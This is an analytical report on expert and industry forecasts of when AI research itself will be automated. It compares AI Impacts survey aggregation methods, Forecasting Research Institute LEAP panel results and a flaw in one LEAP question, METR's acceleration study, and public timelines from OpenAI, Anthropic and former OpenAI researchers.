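In the real data, very few people wrote "never". The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. AI Impacts entered "never" as 100 million years, and roughly 390 people answered this version of the question, so about three such answers would be enough to produce that mean. In 2022, AI Impacts instead used the largest number of years that anyone else gave. The choice makes no practical difference to the aggregate forecast, because the person's probability curve stays at zero for the next few centuries either way.

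Respondents who give very distant dates also have this effect. About 15% of the people who gave a number of years for FAOL put the 50% chance at least 200 years away, and most of them would add very little to the average in 2116. Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 and found two large clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. An aggregate of about 50% at the end of the century therefore comes mostly from two groups that disagree and are each quite confident, so it doesn't represent the typical respondent's view.

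### The aggregate and the typical respondent

Averaging exaggerates the wait for FAOL, but the median answer, which is less affected by these extremes, is also a long wait. In the fixed-probabilities wording, the median was 70 years, or 2093. That is 23 years earlier than the aggregate, but part of the difference comes from the wording, since the aggregate also includes the fixed-years answers.

At the early end, averaging has the opposite effect and makes the date earlier. The aggregate gives FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, 14 years after the survey. When one wording asked how long it would take to reach a 10% chance, the median answer was 40 years. When the other asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 2%. The aggregate reaches 10% so soon because a minority of respondents expect full automation early.

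For HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations, including AI researcher, Adamczewski found that the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. In the 2016 survey, the median answer for AI researcher in the fixed-probabilities wording was 50 years, while the aggregate forecasts by region ran from 80 to 124 years. Here too, wording and averaging both contribute to the difference.

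A reader who has no idea which camp is right can reasonably use the mean, which expresses that uncertainty by giving each respondent's curve equal weight. The median better describes what a typical respondent thinks. Adamczewski prefers the median, but reports "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. The ordinary mean of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, and raising the lower forecast to 1% barely changes it. The same change raises the geometric mean of odds from about 1% to about 3%. This method fails on the survey data because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can force the result to 0% or 100%.

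Adamczewski's own headline figure pools the answers about tasks and occupations, gives the two questions equal weight, and takes the median:

| Adamczewski's calculations | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 date for FAOL is six years earlier than the published one, even though the method is nominally the same. The pooled forecast includes all the late answers about occupations, but it still reaches 80% slightly before the HLMI forecast because the median is not affected by how late the latest answers are.

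Pooling stops people from picking whichever date suits them. Adamczewski also points out that AI Impacts already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so it has no principled reason to stop there. But the pooled date of 2073 leaves out the most interesting finding, that people give very different answers to questions that should have the same answer. It also leaves out how much they disagree with each other. For 2048, the middle half of the pooled respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

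### The order of the jobs

The date for AI researcher is therefore very uncertain, because it depends on how the question was worded, how the answers were averaged and, for many respondents, extrapolation beyond the answers they gave.

The order of the four jobs is more reliable than their dates. Each person in the occupation group dated all four jobs under the same definition and wording, so a wording that produces later dates should affect all of them. AI researcher came last in all three surveys. In 2016 the margin was wide enough to hold across methods, since even under the wording that gives earlier dates, the median for AI researcher was 50 years, later than the aggregate of 37 years for surgeon.

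The two earliest jobs are harder to rank. Truck driver came before retail salesperson in 2016 and after it in 2023, but both came well before surgeon each time.

AI Impacts always listed the four occupations in the same order, with AI researcher last, and people might give later dates as they go down a list. But surgeon, listed second, got a much later date than retail salesperson, listed third, so respondents were not just following the order of the list. There is no similar evidence for the claim that AI researcher comes after HLMI, because that claim compares answers from different people to questions with different definitions. The choice between "task" and "occupation" alone can move a date by about 70 years.

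## Expert panels and surveys since 2024

The main expert surveys of 2025 and 2026 report no date by which the job of AI researcher will be automated. Their organizers asked about AI in general, the speed of progress or the economy, so readers have to infer from those answers whether experts still expect the job to be among the last automated. Most of the answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict.

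### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced LEAP, describes monthly surveys in which experts and members of the public give numerical forecasts about AI. The first survey took place in the summer of 2025, and the institute plans to continue through 2028. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its averages is less likely to come from new respondents than a change between two AI Impacts surveys is.

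The first three surveys, which the institute calls waves, drew on these groups:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| AI policy and think tanks | 119 |
| Computer scientists | 76 |
| AI industry | 76 |
| Economists | 68 |
| Superforecasters | 60 |
| General public | 1,400 |

The first four groups make up the "experts", a broader category than the published machine learning researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Fewer than a quarter of the experts are in the computer science group, but this may not matter much because the four groups gave similar forecasts. The institute compared the groups in pairs on every question where one answer could imply more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while about 20 would be expected by chance alone.

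This result is weak evidence against the idea that company insiders expect faster progress than everyone else, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Those 20 are about 6% of the experts, too few to move the panel's median.

### A date for AGI

LEAP's eighth wave included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the closest LEAP comes to a date for automating AI research. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists answered it between April 20 and May 11, 2026. They gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this to happen if it does.

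The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the chance that the panel never agrees AGI exists, or does so only after 2100. To include it, one can multiply the experts' probabilities for each year by 0.8:

| AGI by | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it comes before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
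| Overall | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises steadily between those years. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from two questions, but 2057 is a fairer comparison with the AI Impacts dates than 2050 is.

The definitions also differ:

| | HLMI | FAOL | LEAP's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Every occupation | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
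| Machines must outperform | Human workers | Human workers | A professional at the 90th percentile, as of 2025 |
| Cost | Lower than a person's | Lower than a person's | Up to five times a person's |
| 50% date | 2047 | 2116 | About 2057 |

LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than full automation of labor in several ways. It excludes physical work and a tenth of other tasks, and it allows the machine to cost twice as much as a worker. It is harder to meet because the system must be commercially available and most of the panel must recognize it as AGI, which could happen some time after the system first exists.

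AI research is mainly non-physical, so AGI in this sense can't arrive before AI outperforms a very good AI researcher at nine-tenths of the non-physical work. The LEAP panel's date for that should therefore be no later than about 2057. AI Impacts' 2023 respondents expected the whole job to be automated somewhere between 2053 and 2116, so LEAP's panelists probably expect most of the work to be automated earlier than those respondents expected all of it to be.

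How much earlier depends on what the remaining tenth includes. If it includes choosing what to study and judging the value of the results, the pace of research could still depend on people after AGI arrives. If those tasks took a tenth of a researcher's time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of ten.

The date also doesn't show the order in which occupations pass the test. AGI requires every non-physical occupation to pass, so the last one determines the year. That could be AI research, but it could equally be law or management, with AI research passing decades earlier.

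LEAP's definition refers to human performance in 2025, which gave panelists a more fixed standard for their forecasts than AI Impacts' phrase "present-day occupations".

The same wave included a question about software, which makes up much of an AI researcher's work. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. By May 8, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had passed three hours, close to what the median panelist expected for the end of the year.

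The experts put about twenty years between AI reliably doing day-long software tasks and AGI. Part of that gap has to do with other occupations, and part with waiting for a majority of the panel to agree. But it resembles the gap in the AI Impacts surveys between automating research tasks and automating the research job.

### How far the panel has moved

The institute's post measures a change in the expected importance of AI, although its title refers to updated timelines. The institute reports no earlier answer to the AGI question, so the panel's 2050 date cannot yet be compared with a previous estimate.

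The institute's repeated question is where AI will stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Examples of the higher levels are electricity (8), agriculture (9) and the rise of humans (10). A group of 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, about nine months later.

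| Average expected level | First wave | Eighth wave |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Most participants changed their answers little: 74% ended within one level of where they had started, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters changed most, and by the eighth wave they had nearly caught up with the experts. The level they most often chose as likeliest was "technology of the decade" in the first wave and "technology of the century" in the eighth.

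A higher expected impact by 2040 is consistent with earlier automation of research but doesn't imply it. Someone could raise their estimate because more people had started using AI, without changing their mind about when AI could do any particular job.

### A forecast of other people's answers

LEAP's best-known result concerned a "rapid progress" scenario for the end of 2030, in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The white paper originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario, and contrasted that with company leaders' much bolder predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also presented the figure as the experts' odds.

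The institute had actually asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the discrepancy, and titotal worked out why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has probability $p$. If it happens, the panelist expects a share $a$ of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, a smaller share $b$ will choose it anyway, because people judge the same events differently. The average share to expect is

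$$pa + (1-p)b$$

With $p$ at 23%, $a$ at 90% and $b$ at 20%, this comes to 36%. Using the same numbers, titotal gets the same result for a related version of the question, about the chance that the panel as a whole picks "rapid". In either version, the correct answer is well above the respondent's own probability of rapid progress.

The formula also works in reverse. An answer of 23% could come from people with quite different beliefs:

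| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Panelists may not have done that calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and titotal reports that one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, others the chance that most of the panel would choose it, and others the share they were supposed to give. The average combines these answers, and no later analysis can separate them.

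The institute corrected the white paper, which now describes the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, an economist who helps lead the project, defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas the institute can count the panel's votes and check who predicted them. Karger also objected that the white paper's main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the mistake doesn't invalidate the rest. It would still have been better to ask for the probability directly and add a second question for scoring, as titotal suggests.

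Bouchard also objected to the slow scenario, in which some homes have robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher by 2030. Anyone who expected less than that still had to pick "slow" as the nearest match, and reading such an ambitious description of slow progress may have made the other two scenarios seem more likely.

The AGI question also relies on the panel's future opinion, but the problem is smaller there. Panelists gave the probability that a majority will agree, which would differ from their own view of AGI mainly if they expected their colleagues to be too slow or too quick to recognize it.

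### What economists expect by 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute study of the American economy, uses similar scenarios. The study ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong records, and 401 members of the public. The institute presents their answers about the scenarios as probabilities.

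On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance of best matching 2030 and the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The AI experts gave the two a combined 62%, close to the economists' 61%.

The moderate scenario includes AI that runs semi-autonomous research laboratories and completes coding tasks that would take a person five days. These abilities cover a good part of AI researchers' work, particularly the engineering and debugging that took up much of their time in Owen's interviews. A scenario can be the best match without every detail coming true, so 62% isn't the probability of those two abilities. Still, the experts put most of their probability on futures in which AI does a large share of research work within about five years. LEAP's date for AGI is two or three decades later, which suggests that these panels expect partial automation of AI research long before full automation.

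The rest of the study is about the economy. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% in 2050, or 3.5% in the rapid scenario. Even then, they expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6% in 2025, and attributed only about half of the fall to AI.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the experts' forecasts differed mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI will improve. The modest numbers therefore do not necessarily mean that the experts expect slow AI progress. An economist can expect AI to do most research by 2035 and still forecast ordinary growth, for instance because power plants take years to build or because companies are slow to reorganize.

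### Surveys of opinion

Some of the larger surveys of AI researchers cover what they worry about or want. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team valued the answers as a record of how researchers see the risks now, not as forecasts.

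A survey covered by Tech Brew (2025) compared researchers' views with the public debate. Its organizers concluded that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to the technology are less certain about it than its best-known promoters. If so, confident statements from company leaders may be a poor guide to what the researchers around them think. However, researchers' uncertainty about AI doesn't necessarily mean they expect it to arrive late.

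*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is weak evidence about when they expect AI to improve itself. Many may favor a slowdown because they expect it soon, since there is less reason to slow down something that is a century away. But they may also be concerned about harms that AI is already causing, or think even a small chance of disaster is too much.

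### The wave on AI research

The Forecasting Research Institute ran LEAP's fourth wave, on AI research, between November 20 and December 20, 2025. It designed the questions around the idea that AI might speed up its own development, but the results it highlights in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* are indirect indicators covering a programming test, hiring, company values and data centers.

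The programming test was the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult coding problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of that section in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

The business questions offer another way to look at the automation of research. If AI took over most of the work at an AI company, the company could keep its value with far fewer people, and its value per employee would soar. A company that needed only a tenth of its staff would be worth ten times as much per head. The experts expected much less than that:

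| Median expert forecast | At the time of the survey | End of 2030 | End of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million | $20 million | $32 million |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7% | close to 7% | 7.8% |

An increase of about 125% in fifteen years could easily come from ordinary growth in the companies' value. The hiring forecast supports the same reading, since these companies are still expected to hire beginners in 2040, though in a smaller proportion than the 15% of 2019 and 2023.

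Yet the same experts gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will each have reported a value of $10 billion or more. That is at least $2 billion per employee, a hundred times the average they forecast for top AI companies in 2030. They seem to expect that a few people with AI will be able to build extremely valuable companies, while the large companies continue to employ thousands.

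These are forecasts of what companies will do, so they can't show when AI will be able to do the research. A company whose researchers become ten times as productive might hire more of them, and investors' enthusiasm also affects the company's value. Some panelists attributed the high values to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn more without adding staff, and either view can lead to the same forecast.

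### Six years of progress in two

In the summer of 2025, METR ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that came closer to addressing what would follow if AI could do AI research. They asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely progress was to become three times as fast (METR, 2025).

The study measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute quadruples. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

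This threshold is demanding because growth compounds. If effective compute grew by a factor of $r$ a year between 2018 and 2024, it grew by a factor of $r^6$ over the six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow by a factor of $r^3$ a year. If $r$ were 5, the annual growth factor would have to rise from 5 to 125.

The participants answered again assuming that AI had gained certain abilities by 2027, including outperforming human researchers on open-ended research projects that take a month.

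| Median probability of a threefold acceleration | No assumption | If AI beats people at month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this study and states that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" under the assumption, but does not make clear that this figure is the superforecasters' estimate. The experts' estimate barely changed, so the assumption brought the superforecasters close to the experts' original estimate.

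The experts may have changed their views so little because they already expected AI to beat people at month-long projects by 2027, so the assumption gave them no new information. Or they may have thought that this ability wouldn't speed up progress much by itself, for example because computing power would still be scarce. The first explanation certainly applies to another assumption in the study, about high scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks. Many participants thought AI would reach those scores by 2027 anyway, and neither group found them very informative.

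The superforecasters' answers put a limit on how likely they thought the month-long ability was. A threefold acceleration has to be at least as likely as the combination of the ability and the acceleration, so

$$P(\text{ability}) \le \frac{P(\text{acceleration})}{P(\text{acceleration} \mid \text{ability})} = \frac{0.08}{0.18} \approx 0.44$$

Someone who held both median views could give AI at most a 44% chance of beating human researchers at month-long projects by 2027. The same calculation gives a limit of 98% for the experts, which is too high to be very informative.

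METR describes the results as only suggestive. With groups this small, one or two people can shift a median, and on several questions answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. METR chose the "experts" for research experience or for experience in forecasting AI, not as a sample of AI researchers. Five of the eight had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine learning research.

Another of the study's assumptions was that a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers, which is close to what AI Impacts meant by automating the occupation. Under that assumption, the study's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. Since the experts' overall estimate for the acceleration was 20%, by the same reasoning someone with their median views could give such an agreement by 2027 at most a 40% chance.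 Their actual estimate may have been far lower, but this limit leaves open the possibility by 2027 of something that a typical respondent to the AI Impacts surveys would have placed many decades away.

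## What people inside AI companies expect

Most of the dates that current and former company insiders have publicly given for automating AI research fall between 2026 and 2030, decades earlier than the survey dates. But some of these people mean a system that can do an intern's tasks, while others mean one that builds its own successor without human help. Only a few give a probability.

### Public dates

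OpenAI first gave its dates in a livestream in October 2025. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced AI research by March 2028. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) gives the most explicit probabilities in the newsletter issue *Import AI 455*.

Two former OpenAI researchers gave dates in interviews that the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn summarized. 许's *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年* covers an interview with Jerry Tworek, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who now runs Core Automation, a start-up that wants AI to do its AI research. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* covers a podcast with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The other guests were Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, two smaller AI companies.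 The newest forecast is in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a post about how well OpenAI's models predict text.

| Who | When | Milestone | Date or probability | How much of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Part: well-defined tasks under human direction |
| OpenAI | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Most: people supervise |
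| Clark | May 2026 | A leading model trains its own successor | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | All |
| Tworek | August 2026 | People stop playing an important role in AI research | At least two years away | Nearly all |
| Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill | September 2026 | AI researchers become ten times as productive | Credible within two years | Most |
| Schulman | September 2026 | AI beats the top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer | Perhaps three to four years away | All, apart from physical work |
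| Pachocki | November 2026 | An "avalanche" of fundamental advances in training | Conceivably 2027 | Unclear |

In 2025, Demis Hassabis said an automated researcher was "a few years away", but he gave no specific year or probability. Clark considers Google DeepMind the most cautious of the three leading companies, though its stated position is still that AI should take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, "when feasible".

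In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement and says it "is starting to happen". Three months earlier, in June, Anthropic had used the same term for full automation and added, "We are not there yet." The two statements are compatible only if Amodei means partial automation. Readers who apply the June definition to his essay will think Anthropic has reported far more automation than it has.

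### Targets, scenarios and forecasts

OpenAI's two dates are targets, which may differ from what the company expects. Managers sometimes pick a date they have a one-in-three chance of meeting because it makes people work faster. OpenAI reports "strong progress" toward the March 2028 goal but gives no probability of reaching it. Fortune (2026) notes that the company published its September post under its own name rather than a researcher's, so the date isn't clearly anyone's personal estimate either.

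In July 2026, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that for most tasks GPT-5.6 would be a better choice than a human research intern. Brown could use GPT-5.6, so his judgment is better evidence than a prediction, but he was comparing the model with the company's least experienced researchers.

Anthropic's official position is more cautious than its co-founder's. Its June 2026 publication, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro, describes three possible futures:

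- Progress stalls, because AI never acquires the judgment of a great researcher or because chips and electricity run short.
- AI does most of the development work, while people still set research directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more.
- AI builds its own successors, and people mostly oversee and verify.

Anthropic considers the first future unlikely, thinks the evidence points to the second, and calls the third plausible without giving a date. A month earlier, Clark had put the chance of the third happening by the end of 2028 at more than 50%. The two views are compatible, because the second future could be a short stage on the way to the third. Clark's figure is a personal estimate, not the company's forecast.

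### How Clark gets to 2028

Clark argues that AI researchers usually make progress by scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it, and scaling it up again. Most of this work is engineering, and Clark thinks AI can already do a very large part of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer design behind current language models, come only every few years.

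Clark puts only 30% on 2027 because he doesn't think AI is creative enough yet to invent radically new ideas. In October 2026, Owen and Bye (2026) found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that leading models still fell far short of matching a recent human invention. But Clark doubts that self-improvement needs much creativity, since an uncreative system could still improve itself, only more slowly.

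Clark writes that the forecast rests mainly on public information, such as papers, test results and products, so the reasoning is easy to check. The forecast therefore draws on less inside knowledge than one might expect from a co-founder of Anthropic, although nobody can completely set aside what they see at work.

The probabilities have an unusual shape. If the 30% refers to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens during 2028, given that it hasn't happened before, is

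$$\frac{0.6-0.3}{1-0.3}\approx 0.43$$

Clark doesn't expect a similar chance in 2029 and the years after. If no such system exists by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that the present approach has a fundamental flaw and that people will have to invent a way past it. Nobody knows how long that would take, so the remaining 40% probability could be spread over decades. Clark and a survey respondent who answers "2060" may therefore disagree only about whether AI needs a new approach, and not about how long one would take.

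Clark's milestone is also easier to reach than full automation as the surveys define it. A model that trained a better successor by running 10,000 routine experiments, where a good human team would have run 50, would reach Clark's milestone. But if it cost more than the team and took longer, the job of AI researcher would still not count as fully automatable, because the surveys' definition requires machines to be better and cheaper than human workers. Clark expects the first demonstrations within a year or two, probably with small models, since the leading ones cost far more to train and depend on the work of many people.

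Speaking to Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark repeated the forecast and added that the trend would, if anything, speed up.

### Ten times as productive

The podcast guests forecast a tenfold gain in productivity, which sounds close to full automation. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work for that gain.

All three guests nevertheless thought AI might not soon be able to do some of the remaining work. Schulman expects the last part left to humans to be defining what people want, even if AI does everything technical. In Schulman's experience, the teams that refine a model after its main training need many people because somebody has to decide how it should behave in countless situations. O'Neill distinguished research with a measurable goal, which AI can optimize, from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. As an example,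 O'Neill said that optimizing AI's game-playing would not have led researchers to train it to predict the next word of a huge body of text instead.

Millidge said a self-driving loop would require AI to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and propose another, and to keep doing this for a long time without drifting off course.

The host asked them what the most likely reason would be if AI capabilities had not exploded by 2036. According to 张, Millidge thought AI might excel on every test and still fail in the real world. Schulman thought the cycle in which new models impress people at first and then start to seem dull with use might repeat more often than people expect. O'Neill said further progress might require a new kind of technology that today's AI can't help to invent, which is similar to the scenario behind Clark's 40%.

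Schulman also forecast that in perhaps three to four years AI will beat top experts at all computer-based work, which includes almost everything an AI researcher does. This is a higher standard than the LEAP panel's definition of AGI, which requires AI to do 90% of tasks at the level of a very good professional. Yet the panel's date for AGI was about 2057. The different definitions therefore don't explain the disagreement, which remains even if Schulman meant three to four years as a possibility rather than the most likely date.

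Tworek's forecast shows how easily a prediction can change when it is reported. The quotation in 许's article is a rough estimate that human researchers will keep an important role for *at least* two more years, but the headline gives them two years *left*, which presents a minimum as a maximum. Elsewhere, the article attributes to Tworek the prediction that in two years the whole loop, from idea to verified result, will run without people, who will matter as little as they do in top-level chess. The headline may therefore accurately reflect Tworek's view, but the quotation alone doesn't support it.

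### An avalanche in 2027

Pachocki's forecast depends on a measure called log-perplexity. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Log-perplexity measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

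where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would score zero.

According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He thinks pretraining research could conceivably produce many fundamental advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, as happened in mathematics.

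Whether 2027 is realistic depends a great deal on a recent change in speed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. From these rates one can work out how long it would take to get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range:

| Rate of improvement | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
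|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| Since February 2026 | 5 months | 6 months |

At the recent rate, which is based on less than a year of data, OpenAI could have such a model well before the end of 2027. At the older rate, it would take until about 2029 or 2030. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The newsletter doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test text.

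It is even harder to say what a model with a score of 0.70 could do. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The score also covers only pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. OpenAI can use Pachocki's range to decide where to look for new abilities, but there is little evidence that one of them will be the ability to do pretraining research.

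### What is known about ordinary staff

People who give interviews and write newsletters may not share their colleagues' views. Asking all the researchers at a company when they expect AI to be able to do their job, and publishing every answer, would be more informative. None of the leading companies appears to have released such a poll. It would be cheap, and if it used AI Impacts' wording, its results could be compared directly with the surveys.

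The nearest thing to a survey of what people inside AI companies expect is a March 2026 poll about productivity, taken among 130 people from Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. If people worked the same hours and did the rest of the work at their old speed, Amdahl's law implies that AI had taken over at least three-quarters of the work on those projects.

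Anthropic suspects that the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. But even an exact figure wouldn't show when respondents expect full automation. Someone who is four times as productive could expect the last quarter of the work to take two years to automate, or forty.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) reports often hearing top industry researchers say that AI will be better than them at their jobs in a few years. This anecdotal evidence doesn't show how many of them think so, but it suggests that the belief isn't confined to executives.

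Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, doubts that people inside AI companies are right, and thinks they hold their view because they are watching models get much better at engineering, particularly at running experiments across large numbers of chips. Lambert also expects models to be superhuman at this within a few years, which will make it far easier to try out ideas, but doesn't expect easier experiments to produce models of a very different kind. Good ideas would become more valuable compared with good execution, and researchers would still have work to do.

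### Interviews with 25 researchers

The best public evidence on people below the top of these companies is an interview study, Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025:

| Employer | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI | 7 |
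| Formerly one of these companies | 4 |
| Universities | 9 |
| Other companies | 3 |
| Nonprofits | 2 |

Field and colleagues found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at two machine learning conferences, and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They asked early participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which probably brought in some sceptics whom ordinary networking would have missed.

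Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. None of the fourteen planned questions asked for a year, so the study has no median date to compare with the surveys'. Participants described how they expected AI to speed up AI research, what might get in the way, and what would change their minds.

Seventeen of them described roughly the same sequence, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a project on its own, and eventually makes discoveries. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

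They disagreed about whether the path is already clear. Most of the current company researchers thought it was fairly clear and that steady improvements to existing methods would be enough. University researchers were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. The four former company researchers had mixed views, while people from nonprofits and other companies mostly saw major obstacles.

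Views did not divide neatly between company researchers and academics. A professor who gave one of the most confident descriptions of a clear path imagined AI searching through the enormous number of choices involved in building a model, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A company researcher said progress might instead take a "quantum leap".

Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder for AI. So the two groups often agree about which part of the job is difficult, but differ over whether more of the same kind of progress will be enough to automate it.

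One company researcher estimated that AI would reach week-long software tasks around the spring of 2027. METR's time horizon for software tasks was then between one and two hours, and the researcher assumed that it would double every four months. Five doublings would take 20 months and bring it to about 40 hours, a full working week. The estimate covers only software tasks of that length, so extending it to the whole job requires a further assumption.

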